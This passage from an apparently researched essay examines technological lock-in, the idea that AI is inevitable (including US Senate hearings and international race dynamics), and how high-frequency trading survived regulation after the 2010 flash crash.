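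*Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) tested stories about QWERTY's origins with probability theory and electronic word searches, and found strong support for David and Arthur. This supports their history of QWERTY more than the claim that the world chose a bad keyboard. David himself replied to critics that disputing one historical case was no substitute for arguing against the theory. He was right, but a theory of how markets can choose badly doesn't show how often they do.

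Other evidence on whether markets get stuck with inferior technologies is mixed. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites a 2009 laboratory experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of this happening. They concluded that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. But a laboratory market has no trained typists or factories, so it omits the costs David thought decisive. In a later experiment, students would have paid to have everyone at their college, including themselves, leave TikTok. Simulations in *Backing the Wrong Horse*, a doctoral dissertation, suggest that the more a technology improves with use, the sooner a market locks in and the more likely it is to pick the worse option. The dissertation's real-world example is the light-water nuclear reactor, which came to dominate worldwide despite growing evidence that other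 designs were better.

The dispute is partly about definitions. Critics, according to FindLaw, say lock-in exists only if a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching would not cost much. Keeping an old technology because replacing it would cost too much doesn't count, since keeping it may well be the efficient choice. Entrenchment is broader and covers good and bad technologies alike. QWERTY could be as good as Dvorak and still be nearly impossible to replace.

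### Removing and modifying

Most regulation changes a technology without removing it, as Cincinnati's 1923 proposal to require speed governors on cars would have done. Modifying an entrenched technology can be much easier than removing it. American cars became smaller, cleaner and more efficient after 1970, when the car was far more entrenched than in 1923. Hughes credited pressure on several parts of the system at once: the 1973 oil embargo raised gasoline prices, buyers turned to compact imports, and environmentalists won laws that manufacturers had opposed. But when officials in the Los Angeles region later proposed larger changes, oil refiners, carmakers, trade unions and devoted drivers together resisted them.

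Arthur's model suggests why a dominant technology can withstand a fair amount of regulation. Suppose technology A leads technology B by 100 adopters, and a safety rule makes A worth 3 less to every buyer. A is still worth 5 more than B even to buyers who naturally prefer B, so no one leaves A. The same lead that makes a small subsidy for B ineffective also protects A from a rule that moderately reduces its value. A company's warning that a rule would kill its product therefore deserves more doubt when the product is entrenched than when it is new.

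Modifying a technology is more disruptive when people have come to rely on the feature being changed. A catalytic converter cleans a car's exhaust without affecting where anyone can live. Cincinnati once voted on whether to require governors that would limit cars to 25 miles per hour. A generation later, that limit would have cut off many suburban commuters from their jobs.

### Signs of entrenchment

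Market share can be a misleading sign of lock-in, although it is the easiest to measure. In Arthur's model, technology A has 60 per cent of the market whether it leads B by six adopters to four or by 600 to 400. B can easily still win at six to four, but A locked in long before reaching 600. To judge whether a technology is locked in, an observer needs to know the size of its lead and the cost of switching as well as its market share.

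Sunk investment is money already spent on things with few other uses. An existing plant only has to cover its running costs to stay open, while a replacement must also pay for construction. The remaining life of the equipment therefore matters as much as its price. During the First World War, the US government began building the Muscle Shoals dam in Alabama to power the production of nitrogen compounds, and in 1933 the dam became the first part of the Tennessee Valley Authority's power system. AI data centers are a large sunk investment too, but their chips become obsolete much faster than a dam does.

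To judge how much jobs protect a technology, it is useful to count the workers whose skills would not transfer and to note where they live. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defense program the Reagan administration organized in 1983, gave contracts to firms in many congressional districts, and Hughes thought this political support added to its momentum. Opponents were able to weaken that momentum only because the Soviet threat collapsed.

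Legal exemptions are another sign that a technology has become hard to remove. The US Clean Air Act of 1970, for example, led to federal emission limits that applied to new power plants but not to most existing ones, which gave owners a reason to keep old plants running. Unruh (2000) argued in *Understanding carbon lock-in* that fossil fuels and the institutions that govern them became locked in together. But an exemption is ambiguous evidence, because lawmakers may grant one when removal would be ruinous or when an industry has good lobbyists.

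A good substitute can make even a heavily entrenched technology easy to abandon. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) extends Hughes's account to systems past their peak, including British coal and American electric streetcars. The streetcar companies had tracks, power stations, trained crews and contracts with city governments, but most American cities still lost their streetcars within a few decades, once riders had cars and buses.

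## Can a belief in inevitability make itself true?

A mistaken belief that nobody can stop a technology may lead people to act in ways that make it unstoppable. Few people work hard for a cause they think is lost, so the fate of a proposed law depends on what people believe about its chances. Belief does not change other factors, such as the cost of tearing up a streetcar line.

### Merton's bank run

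The sociologist Robert Merton (1948) named this kind of belief in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. Such a prophecy starts as "a false definition of the situation" and causes behavior that makes it true. Merton imagined a bank that was sound in 1932 until a rumor spread that it was insolvent. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money and ruined the bank within two days. Anyone who had spread the rumor could then cite the bank's failure as proof that they had been right. Merton saw the same pattern when two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each arms to defend itself, the other takes this as a threat, and the preparations help to bring on the war.

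Merton noted that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Likewise, if nothing people do could stop a technology, calling it unstoppable is correct but does not help bring it about. The claim is a self-fulfilling prophecy only if people could have stopped the technology but did not because they believed it was unstoppable. Much of the argument over inevitability is about which of these two cases applies.

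A prediction can also defeat itself, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy." A forecast that a technology will lead to disaster, for example, may provoke people into preventing it. Jedlička criticizes recent scenarios in which people gradually lose control of society to AI for including many processes that make matters worse but hardly any in which people see what is happening and fight back. The experiments on reactance also suggest that people sometimes push harder against an unwelcome change when they think they can still avoid it.

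### A hundred legislators

A belief can decide a vote. Suppose 70 of 100 legislators favor a limit on some technology, and the limit passes if at least 51 of them campaign for it. Each supporter values the limit at 10 and the time and favors needed to campaign at 4, so a supporter will campaign only if the limit seems to have at least a 40 per cent chance of passing.

| Legislators in favor | What they believe about the limit's chances | Number who campaign | Result |
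|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | All think 20 per cent | 0 | Fails |
| 70 | All think 50 per cent | 70 | Passes |
| 70 | 20 think 20 per cent, 50 think 50 per cent | 50 | Fails |
| 30 | All think 50 per cent | 30 | Fails |

In each of the first two rows, 70 legislators favor the limit, but the results are opposite. The third row shows that opponents don't have to discourage everyone. If they persuade 20 of the 70 supporters that the cause is hopeless, the limit fails by one vote, although nobody has changed their mind about whether it is a good idea.

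In the fourth row the pessimists are right. With 30 supporters the limit fails whatever anyone believes, and a colleague who persuades the supporters to work for something achievable helps them. People who call a technology unstoppable often mean something similar, that campaigning for a hopeless ban wastes effort that could go into rules with a chance of passing.

Real legislators are more complicated. Some campaign for doomed bills to draw attention to a problem, and some stay home when a bill seems certain to pass, which can defeat it. But the example suggests a remedy, which is for supporters to sign a pledge to campaign that binds them only once 51 have signed. If too few joined, no signer would have to campaign, so even a legislator who thought the odds were poor could safely sign, and the limit would pass.

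Merton thought that stopping a self-fulfilling prophecy generally requires changing institutional arrangements rather than campaigning to correct the belief. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations during the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the period around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after the government created federal deposit insurance and passed other banking laws, the average was 28 a year. Depositors did not need to believe that their bank was sound, because they would get their money back even if it failed.

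Belief can also help a technology by attracting buyers and money. Suppose buyers in Arthur's model of competing technologies counted the future adopters they expected as well as past ones. A buyer who valued technology A at 8 and technology B at 10 would choose A at once if they expected 100 other people to choose it, because those adopters would raise A's value to 18. If everyone expected B to win, they would all choose B, so whichever technology buyers thought inevitable would win from the first day.

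### The Senate's hearings on AI

The legislators in the example are invented, but Leach (2026) studied how real ones talked about inevitability. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* examines six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages from the hearings by theme. Industry witnesses and senators alike often said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that it was inevitable, and that American companies had to develop it to protect American interests and values.

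William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because companies and researchers had published the algorithms and anyone could send the software anywhere. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that society could adjust, with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach concedes that Altman never called AI inevitable, but argues that offering only those two options assumes that it is.

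Two of the subcommittee's witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development of at least six months. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. His forecast may well have been right. But as a senator he could help create the missing rules, so their absence was a weak reason for him to think that a pause was out of reach.

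Blumenthal still pursued regulation, however. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley published a framework for AI legislation that included licences for developers of advanced models. Altman had proposed a licensing agency at the first hearing. Blumenthal and Altman both treated a halt as unrealistic but still considered substantial rules, so Leach's claim that neither was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power is too strong.

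Leach also claims that the logic of inevitability had "a direct impact" on how senators saw their role. A thematic analysis can show that industry witnesses and senators used the same ideas, but not that the senators got them from the witnesses. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Blumenthal may already have doubted, before any witness spoke, that a pause was possible. Testing whether testimony changed minds would require the senators' views from before the hearings, and ideally those of similar senators who did not attend. It is also hard to say how much inevitability dominated the discussion, because Leach's evidence consists of representative quotations rather than counts, and the paper gives the number of participants as 21 in one place and 16 in another.

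Leach sees a contradiction when witnesses call AI unstoppable but also warn that heavy rules would stifle it. Both claims can be true, since a strict American law might drive companies out of the United States while AI kept advancing elsewhere. But then the witnesses were claiming only that one country could not stop AI alone, which leaves open what several countries could do together.

### Who calls AI inevitable

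*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports that an earlier study of policy documents found that China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. The earlier researchers thought these promises reinforced themselves, since governments that invest because of a promise then need it to come true.

Executives and investors often link inevitability with progress. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, analyzed 14 texts by seven of them and found that ten combined a near-utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. That category is broad, since someone can believe technology is the main source of progress without believing any particular technology is unstoppable. The group was also divided. Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, argued for legal and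 political mechanisms to keep AI under society's control. Pérez-Urbina deliberately makes no claim about how the texts affected readers.

Critics mainly object that talk of inevitability hides people's choices. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) argues that narratives of AI inevitability diminish human agency by presenting technology as advancing independently of human activity and interests. It collects cases of people defying these narratives and sorts them into the four kinds named in its title. These cases are good evidence that people can shape how some institutions use AI. But many people who call AI inevitable mean that more powerful systems will be developed, and the cases are much weaker evidence that anyone could stop that.

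Critics sometimes apply the charge of inevitability too broadly. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one text from each of three groups and argue that all three groups' narratives treat the path of AI as predetermined. One of the groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. But MIRI claims that disaster will follow if people build such systems, and it wants governments to halt or strictly regulate development, which would make no sense if it thought nobody could. Oldenburg and Papyshev also see fatalism among some critics of the AI industry, who think the harms are so deeply rooted that governing AI is futile. That belief could discourage reformers as effectively as an executive's confidence that AI is inevitable.

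### Digital resignation

Ordinary citizens can feel powerless too, as surveys of online privacy show. Marketers often argue that people hand over personal data because they think discounts and free services are a fair exchange. The communication scholars Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper tested this claim in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), a telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users. Eighty-four per cent agreed that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 65 per cent agreed that they had come to accept having little control over it. The researchers classed the 58 per cent who agreed with both statements as resigned.

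A company that looked only at behavior would probably have counted most of these people as satisfied customers. Ignorance does not easily explain their behavior, because people who knew more about marketers' practices were more likely to give up data for a discount. In *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), Draper and Turow argued that companies encourage this resignation, for example through vague and confusing privacy policies. Their evidence was examples of company practice, which cannot show how much of it companies caused.

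The resigned majority resembles the 70 legislators who want a limit and do nothing, except that the survey asked about a person's own control. One internet user has very little, so someone can correctly believe that changing their browser settings is useless and still support a privacy law. Feeling powerless as an individual might even make a law more attractive. Resignation helps make a prediction come true only when people are also resigned about what they could do together.

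### A missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied how inevitable a technology appears and then measured support for regulating it. Researchers could randomly assign people to read that AI will advance whatever governments do, that governments could stop it, or nothing. They could then ask whether people support a limit and, separately, whether they would write to a representative about it. The second question matters more for the prophecy, because the legislators in the example never stopped supporting the limit. Laurin and colleagues came close when they varied whether a rule was certain, but not whether the thing it restricted was unstoppable.

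The closest experiments on AI are those behind *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues. According to the institute's methods supplement, 7,867 American adults took part in three online surveys in 2022 and 2023. Most read a short message on a topic such as what AI is, how biased data distorts its results or who is responsible for fixing the problem. None of the messages stated that AI was or was not inevitable. A control group read nothing. All participants then rated policies such as independent audits of training data, and said how far they agreed that society could realistically reduce bias in AI.

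Explaining how much human work goes into AI made people less likely to think it can function without humans. In focus groups, participants who read that AI is a computer process that finds patterns and has no consciousness stopped talking about it as an outside force taking over society and began describing it as something people could control. The message also calmed their fears. A sense of control could therefore strengthen or weaken support for regulation, since people who think a technology is controllable may see less need for rules.

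### If one country stops

The strongest argument for inevitability is that several countries or firms can build a powerful technology, each would gain a large advantage from having it first, and none can be sure the others have stopped. A country that stops alone therefore gives up the advantage without preventing the technology, and may leave it to someone less careful. The political scientist Allan Dafoe generalized this argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argues that people do choose their technologies, but military and economic competition puts groups that refuse useful ones at a disadvantage, so in the long run the surviving choices look much as if technology had dictated them.

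Whether this makes a race unavoidable depends on what each side would do if it were sure the other had stopped. Suppose two countries can each pause or race, and one of them values the outcomes as follows.

| Its own choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if winning alone is worth less than a joint pause | 2 | 1 |
| Race, if winning alone is worth more than a joint pause | 4 | 1 |

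In the last row, racing is worth more whatever the rival does, so both countries will race even if each trusts the other completely, and the inevitability claim is correct unless something changes the values. In the middle row, the best choice depends on belief. If a country thinks its rival will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Pausing is therefore at least as good as racing when p is one half or more. If both sides think a race is inevitable, both race, and each takes the other's behavior as proof, as in Merton's example of two nations drifting into war.

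Inspections under an agreement can raise each side's confidence that the other has paused, which may be enough when belief is the obstacle. When winning alone is worth 4, a treaty also has to punish a country that races while the other pauses. A penalty of 2 would reduce that payoff to 2 and turn the last row into the middle one. Enforcement is difficult because a government that expects a decisive military advantage may accept a very large penalty. Inspectors would also find huge data centers more easily than a better algorithm.

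Restraint can be possible without everyone's consent when developers depend on the same few suppliers. Dally was right that nobody can recall published algorithms, but training the most powerful models also takes large numbers of advanced chips, which can't be sent electronically. The Dutch company ASML has been the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. A few governments acting together could therefore slow development in countries that never agreed to a pause. But those governments would have to keep agreeing, and cutting off a rival gives it a strong reason to develop its own machines and get more out of older chips.

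Another reply is that people who make the race argument tend to confuse two claims, that somebody will eventually build a technology and that we must build it now. The first can be true while the second is false. A country with a 24-month lead could pause for six months to test its systems and still be 18 months ahead, provided its rival did not speed up. With a three-month lead, the same pause would put it three months behind, so it would need its rival to pause too to stay ahead.

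## How did high-frequency trading survive the 2010 flash crash?

In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell shares and other financial contracts within thousandths of a second, usually with no person approving each trade. The firms hold what they buy for seconds or minutes and tend to end the day with almost no holdings. Many are market makers, which offer to buy and to sell the same share at the same time. A firm that buys at $20.00 and sells at $20.01 earns the one-cent difference, called the spread, on each share. Other firms look for prices in one market that lag behind prices in another. Korsmo (2013), in *High-Frequency Trading*, wrote that these traders had gone from nothing to perhaps a majority of all trading within a few years, and had largely driven out the traditional market makers.

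In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. Many people blamed high-frequency traders.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Markets were nervous before the crash because riots in Greece had raised fears of a European debt crisis. By 2 p.m. in New York the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, had fallen 2.9 per cent.

At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, and investors who own shares can sell it to protect themselves against a fall in the market. The seller was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed of Kansas, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures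 Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed what followed. Their findings, released that September, are part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

The fund company left the selling to a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule used volume as a proxy for the number of willing buyers, but volume can rise without more of them. Over the three previous days the market had traded about 6,000 contracts a minute, at which pace the program would sell 540 a minute. If volume jumped to 60,000, it would sell 5,400 in the next minute, even if the extra trades were only dealers passing the same contracts back and forth.

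High-frequency traders were among the first to buy what the program sold, but they avoid holding large positions, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The staff compared this to a game of hot potato. By 2:45:28, outstanding buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level.

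An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place orders during the pause, but no trades went through. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The program had sold only about 35,000 of its contracts by then, and it sold the rest as prices recovered, so the amount of selling alone cannot explain the crash. Earlier in the year, the same company had sold as many contracts as the whole program, over more than five hours.

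The trouble had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data. Market makers offered worse prices, traded less or withdrew, according to the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA (2020). Some customers' orders were then filled at "stub quotes", unrealistic prices that market makers had posted only because they were required to quote something. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 p.m. to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 a minute later. The exchanges later canceled the more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

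At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. More than half of that fall came within about five minutes. Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m., and the Dow closed down 348 points.

### Who caused it?

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before, including which account was on each side. From more than 15,000 accounts, they identified those that traded constantly while holding little, and classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. These 16 made up 34 per cent of trading volume on the three earlier days and 29 per cent on the day of the crash.

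The 16 high-frequency trading accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy, so the high-frequency traders could have absorbed little more than an eighth of the difference. The relationship between their holdings and prices did not change significantly as the market fell, but it did for slower market makers.

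These findings indicate that high-frequency traders did not panic, at least in this market. But the market was still vulnerable, because it had come to rely on traders whose usual behavior gave it very little support against a large sale. The study covers only futures, so it does not examine the firms that switched off their systems for trading shares.

In April 2015 US authorities charged another trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing and accused him of contributing to the crash from his home in west London. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others misread supply and demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program kept $170 million to $200 million of sell orders in the E-mini market on 6 May, 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders. It changed the orders more than 81,000 times that day,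 mostly to keep them just out of reach of buyers. Sarao admitted the spoofing and agreed to pay more than $38 million.

His guilt does not establish what caused the crash. He canceled the orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest fall. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined every E-mini order and found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no relationship with later price movements. They thought it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash, and found the staff's explanation consistent with the data. They could not rule out that some programs read those distant orders and withdrew because of them.

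Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund arrived increasingly late as the crash began. Prices started to recover soon after the feed began labeling the late reports as delayed. The delays may have led traders to distrust their data and stop buying, or the rush of trading may have caused the delays. The evidence best supports attributing the crash to a large, badly designed sale in a nervous market with few committed buyers, but nobody can test what would have happened without one of these factors.

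### "The robots must die"

Critics immediately called for an end to high-frequency trading. *High frequency trading* (Barr, 2010), published in *Fortune* the day after the crash, was subtitled "Why the robots must die". Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading told Barr that "we need to get all these fast-trading jokers out of here", but his proposals were milder. He wanted spreads to widen from a penny to a nickel or a dime, a fee on traders who cancel orders, and an end to payments for supplying quotes. These changes would have cut the profits of fast trading without banning it.

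Financial professionals shared some of the anger. In a June 2010 survey that Kirilenko and colleagues cite in a presentation of their study, more than 80 per cent of American advisers to small investors blamed the volatility mainly on overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading. But the advisers could blame high-frequency trading and still expect it to continue.

Regulators never came close to a ban. Two weeks after the crash, before anyone knew its cause, SEC chair Mary Schapiro was working with the exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares. The staff report in September contained no policy recommendations, which annoyed Saluzzi. An advisory committee made recommendations the following February. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* describes the SEC's approach over the next few years as "fine tuning".

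| Date | American rule | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | Single-stock circuit breakers | A pause in a share's trading after its price moved 10 per cent in five minutes |
| November 2010 | Stub quote ban | Market makers must quote prices within a set distance of the market price |
| November 2010 | Market access rule | Brokers must check orders against risk limits before the orders reach an exchange |
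| Approved 2012, in force from 2013 | Limit up-limit down | No trades outside a moving price band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays stuck at its edge |
| Approved 2012, in force from 2013 | Market-wide circuit breakers | A 15-minute halt when the S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 per cent in a day, and closure for the day at 20 per cent |
| July 2012 | Rule 613 | Exchanges must build a Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of orders and trades |
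| November 2014 | Regulation SCI | Exchanges and some other venues must set and meet standards for their computer systems |

Market-wide circuit breakers existed in 2010, but they would have halted trading only after the Dow fell 10 per cent, and the flash crash stopped just short of that. The limit up-limit down rule keeps trades in most large companies' shares within 5 per cent of the average price over the past five minutes. Under that rule, Accenture's shares could not have fallen to a cent in three minutes.

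The pauses have a mixed record. On 24 August 2015 they were triggered nearly 1,300 times, but shares in General Electric, J.P. Morgan and Ford still fell by more than 20 per cent. Ted Kaufman, who had pressed for tougher rules as a senator, called circuit breakers a Band-Aid in 2010 and wrote in *Preventing the Next Flash Crash* (Kaufman, 2016) that the events of that August day had proved him right. Most of the pauses were in funds that hold many companies' shares, and traders struggle to price these funds while trading in the underlying shares has stopped. The market-wide breakers worked better in March 2020, when they stopped trading four times as Covid-19 spread and the market reopened smoothly each time.

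### Knight Capital

The market access rule did not prevent the next disaster. Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, installed new software in the summer of 2012 on seven of the eight servers that needed it. The update reused an old setting, and on the eighth server that setting switched on a program that Knight had stopped using years earlier. When the market opened on 1 August, the server began sending orders without keeping track of how many it had already filled. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

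The SEC put Knight's loss at more than $460 million. Other firms rescued Knight within days, and a competitor, Getco, took it over the following year. In October 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule, because the firm had no control that would have stopped the orders.

Knight's loss fell mainly on its owners, not the public. Korsmo argued that high-frequency traders or other sophisticated firms bear many of the most obvious risks first, which gives them a reason to be careful. This may also help explain why Knight's collapse didn't produce a stronger campaign against high-frequency trading. Few savers lost money, and the software failure made Knight look badly run.

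### *Flash Boys* and the rules that failed

Public anger next focused on fairness. In *Flash Boys* (2014), Michael Lewis described how a large investor's order, split among several exchanges, reached one of them slightly before the rest. A fast trader who saw the first part could buy the remaining shares elsewhere and sell them to the investor at a higher price. The SEC Historical Society reports strong public pressure to abolish high-frequency trading, especially after the book came out. Mary Jo White, the SEC's chair, had already complained in 2013 that much of the debate seemed "rooted more in anecdote" than in evidence.

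Private investors got a remedy before the government produced one. Brad Katsuyama, the hero of *Flash Boys*, had founded IEX, a trading venue that delayed orders by 350 millionths of a second by sending them through a coil of cable. The delay gave IEX time to update its prices before a fast trader could exploit old ones. Established exchanges objected, but the SEC approved IEX as an exchange in June 2016. It has handled only a few per cent of American share trading. This may be because investors care less about speed than the book's sales suggested, but brokers usually choose where to send orders, and many exchanges pay them for the business.

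The CFTC went further than the SEC and then retreated. In November 2015 it proposed Regulation AT (for "automated trading"), under which many firms would have had to register, test their programs and keep their source code open to government inspection without a subpoena. The firms objected most to the source code provision because the code contained their trade secrets. The CFTC softened that provision in 2016 and dropped the whole proposal in June 2020. That December it adopted three brief principles that left exchanges to set the details. The SEC also failed to bring more fast traders under its supervision. In February 2024 it adopted a rule that would have made some of them register as dealers, but a federal court in Texas threw it out that November.

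The European Union regulates high-frequency trading more directly. Its financial markets law, MiFID II, took effect in January 2018. It defines the practice and requires firms to obtain authorization, test their algorithms and keep records of their orders. Exchanges must limit how many orders a firm sends for each trade it makes. Firms that use algorithms to make markets must sign agreements to keep quoting prices for much of the day, unless circumstances are exceptional. This rule partly addresses the disappearance of buyers in 2010.

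Europe also came closer than the United States to adopting a rule that could have ended much of the business. In 2012 the European Parliament voted to make every order stay in place for at least half a second, which would have stopped market makers from withdrawing old prices before others could exploit them. Negotiators removed the rule from the final law, and Europe licensed high-frequency trading instead.

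### Narrower spreads and a wasteful race

The strongest argument for high-frequency trading is that it makes trading cheaper. With a one-cent spread, an investor who buys 100 shares and immediately sells them loses $1. With the nickel Saluzzi proposed, the loss would be $5. Spreads narrowed dramatically as computers took over trading, but that alone is weak evidence for the argument, because American exchanges also switched from quoting prices in sixteenths of a dollar to pennies in 2001.

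*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) examines a change at the New York Stock Exchange, which began publishing its best prices automatically in 2003. The change made computer trading easier and reached different groups of shares at different times. Spreads on large companies' shares narrowed as it reached them, but small companies' shares showed no clear benefit. Malinova, Park and Riordan found similar evidence in Canada, where fast market makers cut back and spreads widened after the regulator began charging firms for each order message in 2012.

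The best evidence of harm concerns the race for speed. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied the E-mini, which trades in Chicago, and a fund that tracks the same index and trades near New York. Their prices move together over a minute, but barely do over a few thousandths of a second. Whenever one price moves first, a fast trader can make a nearly riskless profit on the other. Years of investment in speed cut the typical length of these opportunities from 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 to seven in 2011, but the profit from each hardly changed. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and the New York area, which saved roughly three thousandths of a second.

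Ordinary investors pay for part of this race through the spread. Suppose a market maker trades one share with each of nine ordinary investors between sudden 10-cent jumps in the share's value, and after each jump a faster trader buys a share from it at the old price. If the market maker charges everyone 1 cent a share, it earns 9 cents from the investors and loses 9 cents to the fast trader (the 10-cent jump less the 1-cent charge), so it cannot charge less without losing money. Without the fast trader, competition could push the charge close to zero.

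Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders over a short interval and fill them at a single price, instead of handling them one at a time. A tiny advantage in speed would then be worth almost nothing, and traders would have to compete on price. They first suggested holding an auction every second, then every tenth of a second in the version published in 2015. No major American stock exchange has replaced continuous trading with such auctions.

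Kirilenko and colleagues found the same behavior in the E-mini. Their 16 fast accounts normally made about 34 per cent of the purchases that accepted a seller's posted price, but 58 per cent of those just before the price rose. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) used London Stock Exchange records that included failed orders, which showed who lost each race as well as who won. Races made up about a fifth of trading in large British companies. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent, and that about $5 billion a year was at stake in share markets worldwide.

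The two sets of evidence are consistent, because fast traders charge less than the people they replaced but more than they would in a market with no speed race. This is a much stronger argument for redesigning exchanges than for removing the computers.

### The audit trail

The staff took nearly five months to report on the crash, partly because no single record showed who had placed which orders on which exchange. Kaufman had urged the SEC in 2010 to create one, and the heads of both agencies talked of having it within three years. The SEC adopted a rule requiring the record in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan for it in 2016. The exchanges reported the system complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

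By then markets had outgrown the 2016 plan, which expected about 14.6 trillion records a year. The system took in 154 trillion events in 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The SEC had estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 came to more than $248 million. Critics also feared a government database of everyone's trades, and the SEC gradually let the exchanges remove names, addresses and other personal details.

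In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's method of sharing the cost of the consolidated audit trail. Since then the SEC has relaxed some requirements, and in March 2026 it approved storing the data for less time and processing it less, as XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports. The system's 2026 budget fell to about $156 million. In its review that April, the SEC asked whether to replace the system with a different one, according to the law firm Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*.

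Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that in November the SEC proposed keeping the audit trail but taking it over and running it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would go on reporting substantially the same data. Public comments are due by 25 January 2027. The change could end years of disputes over costs, but the main tool for investigating another flash crash would then depend on Congress's yearly budget decisions.

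High-frequency trading itself faces no comparable threat. There is no official count of how much trading it accounts for, partly because American law does not define it, but outside estimates have mostly stayed near half of American stock trading since 2010. According to SEC staff, the typical number of daily price quotes for US options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell at a set price, rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

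### Which route did the work?

High-frequency trading seems to have survived mainly because it was already entrenched when the flash crash caused alarm. By contrast, people in American cities objected to cars in the 1920s, when most of them did not own one. By May 2010, fast traders already did about half of share trading, and few traditional market makers remained to take over. A sudden ban would probably have raised costs for ordinary savers and left exchanges short of buyers for a time. Regulators could have phased it out or redesigned the auctions, but either would have taken years and required a clear majority at the SEC.

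Repair also helped. The ban on stub quotes and the price bands addressed the strangest events of the day within a few years, and the market access rule let the SEC punish firms like Knight. But these repairs left the speed race almost untouched, so they cannot explain why complaints about it lost force. The evidence for habituation is weaker. After a similar swing in the market for US government bonds in October 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues suggested that such events might be part of a "new normal", but no series of polls shows whether the public grew used to them. Resignation seems to have played little part among the leading critics, who kept proposing changes and even opened their own exchange.

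High-frequency trading only loosely fits the shift from seeming unsustainable to seeming inevitable. Some prominent critics wanted it gone, and many professionals blamed it for the crash, but there is little sign that most people ever thought it could not continue. The crash was unusually easy to forgive, because prices recovered within half an hour and the exchanges canceled the worst trades. If prices had plunged just before the 4 p.m. close, Asian markets might have opened on those prices, and regulators might have faced a much angrier public the next morning.

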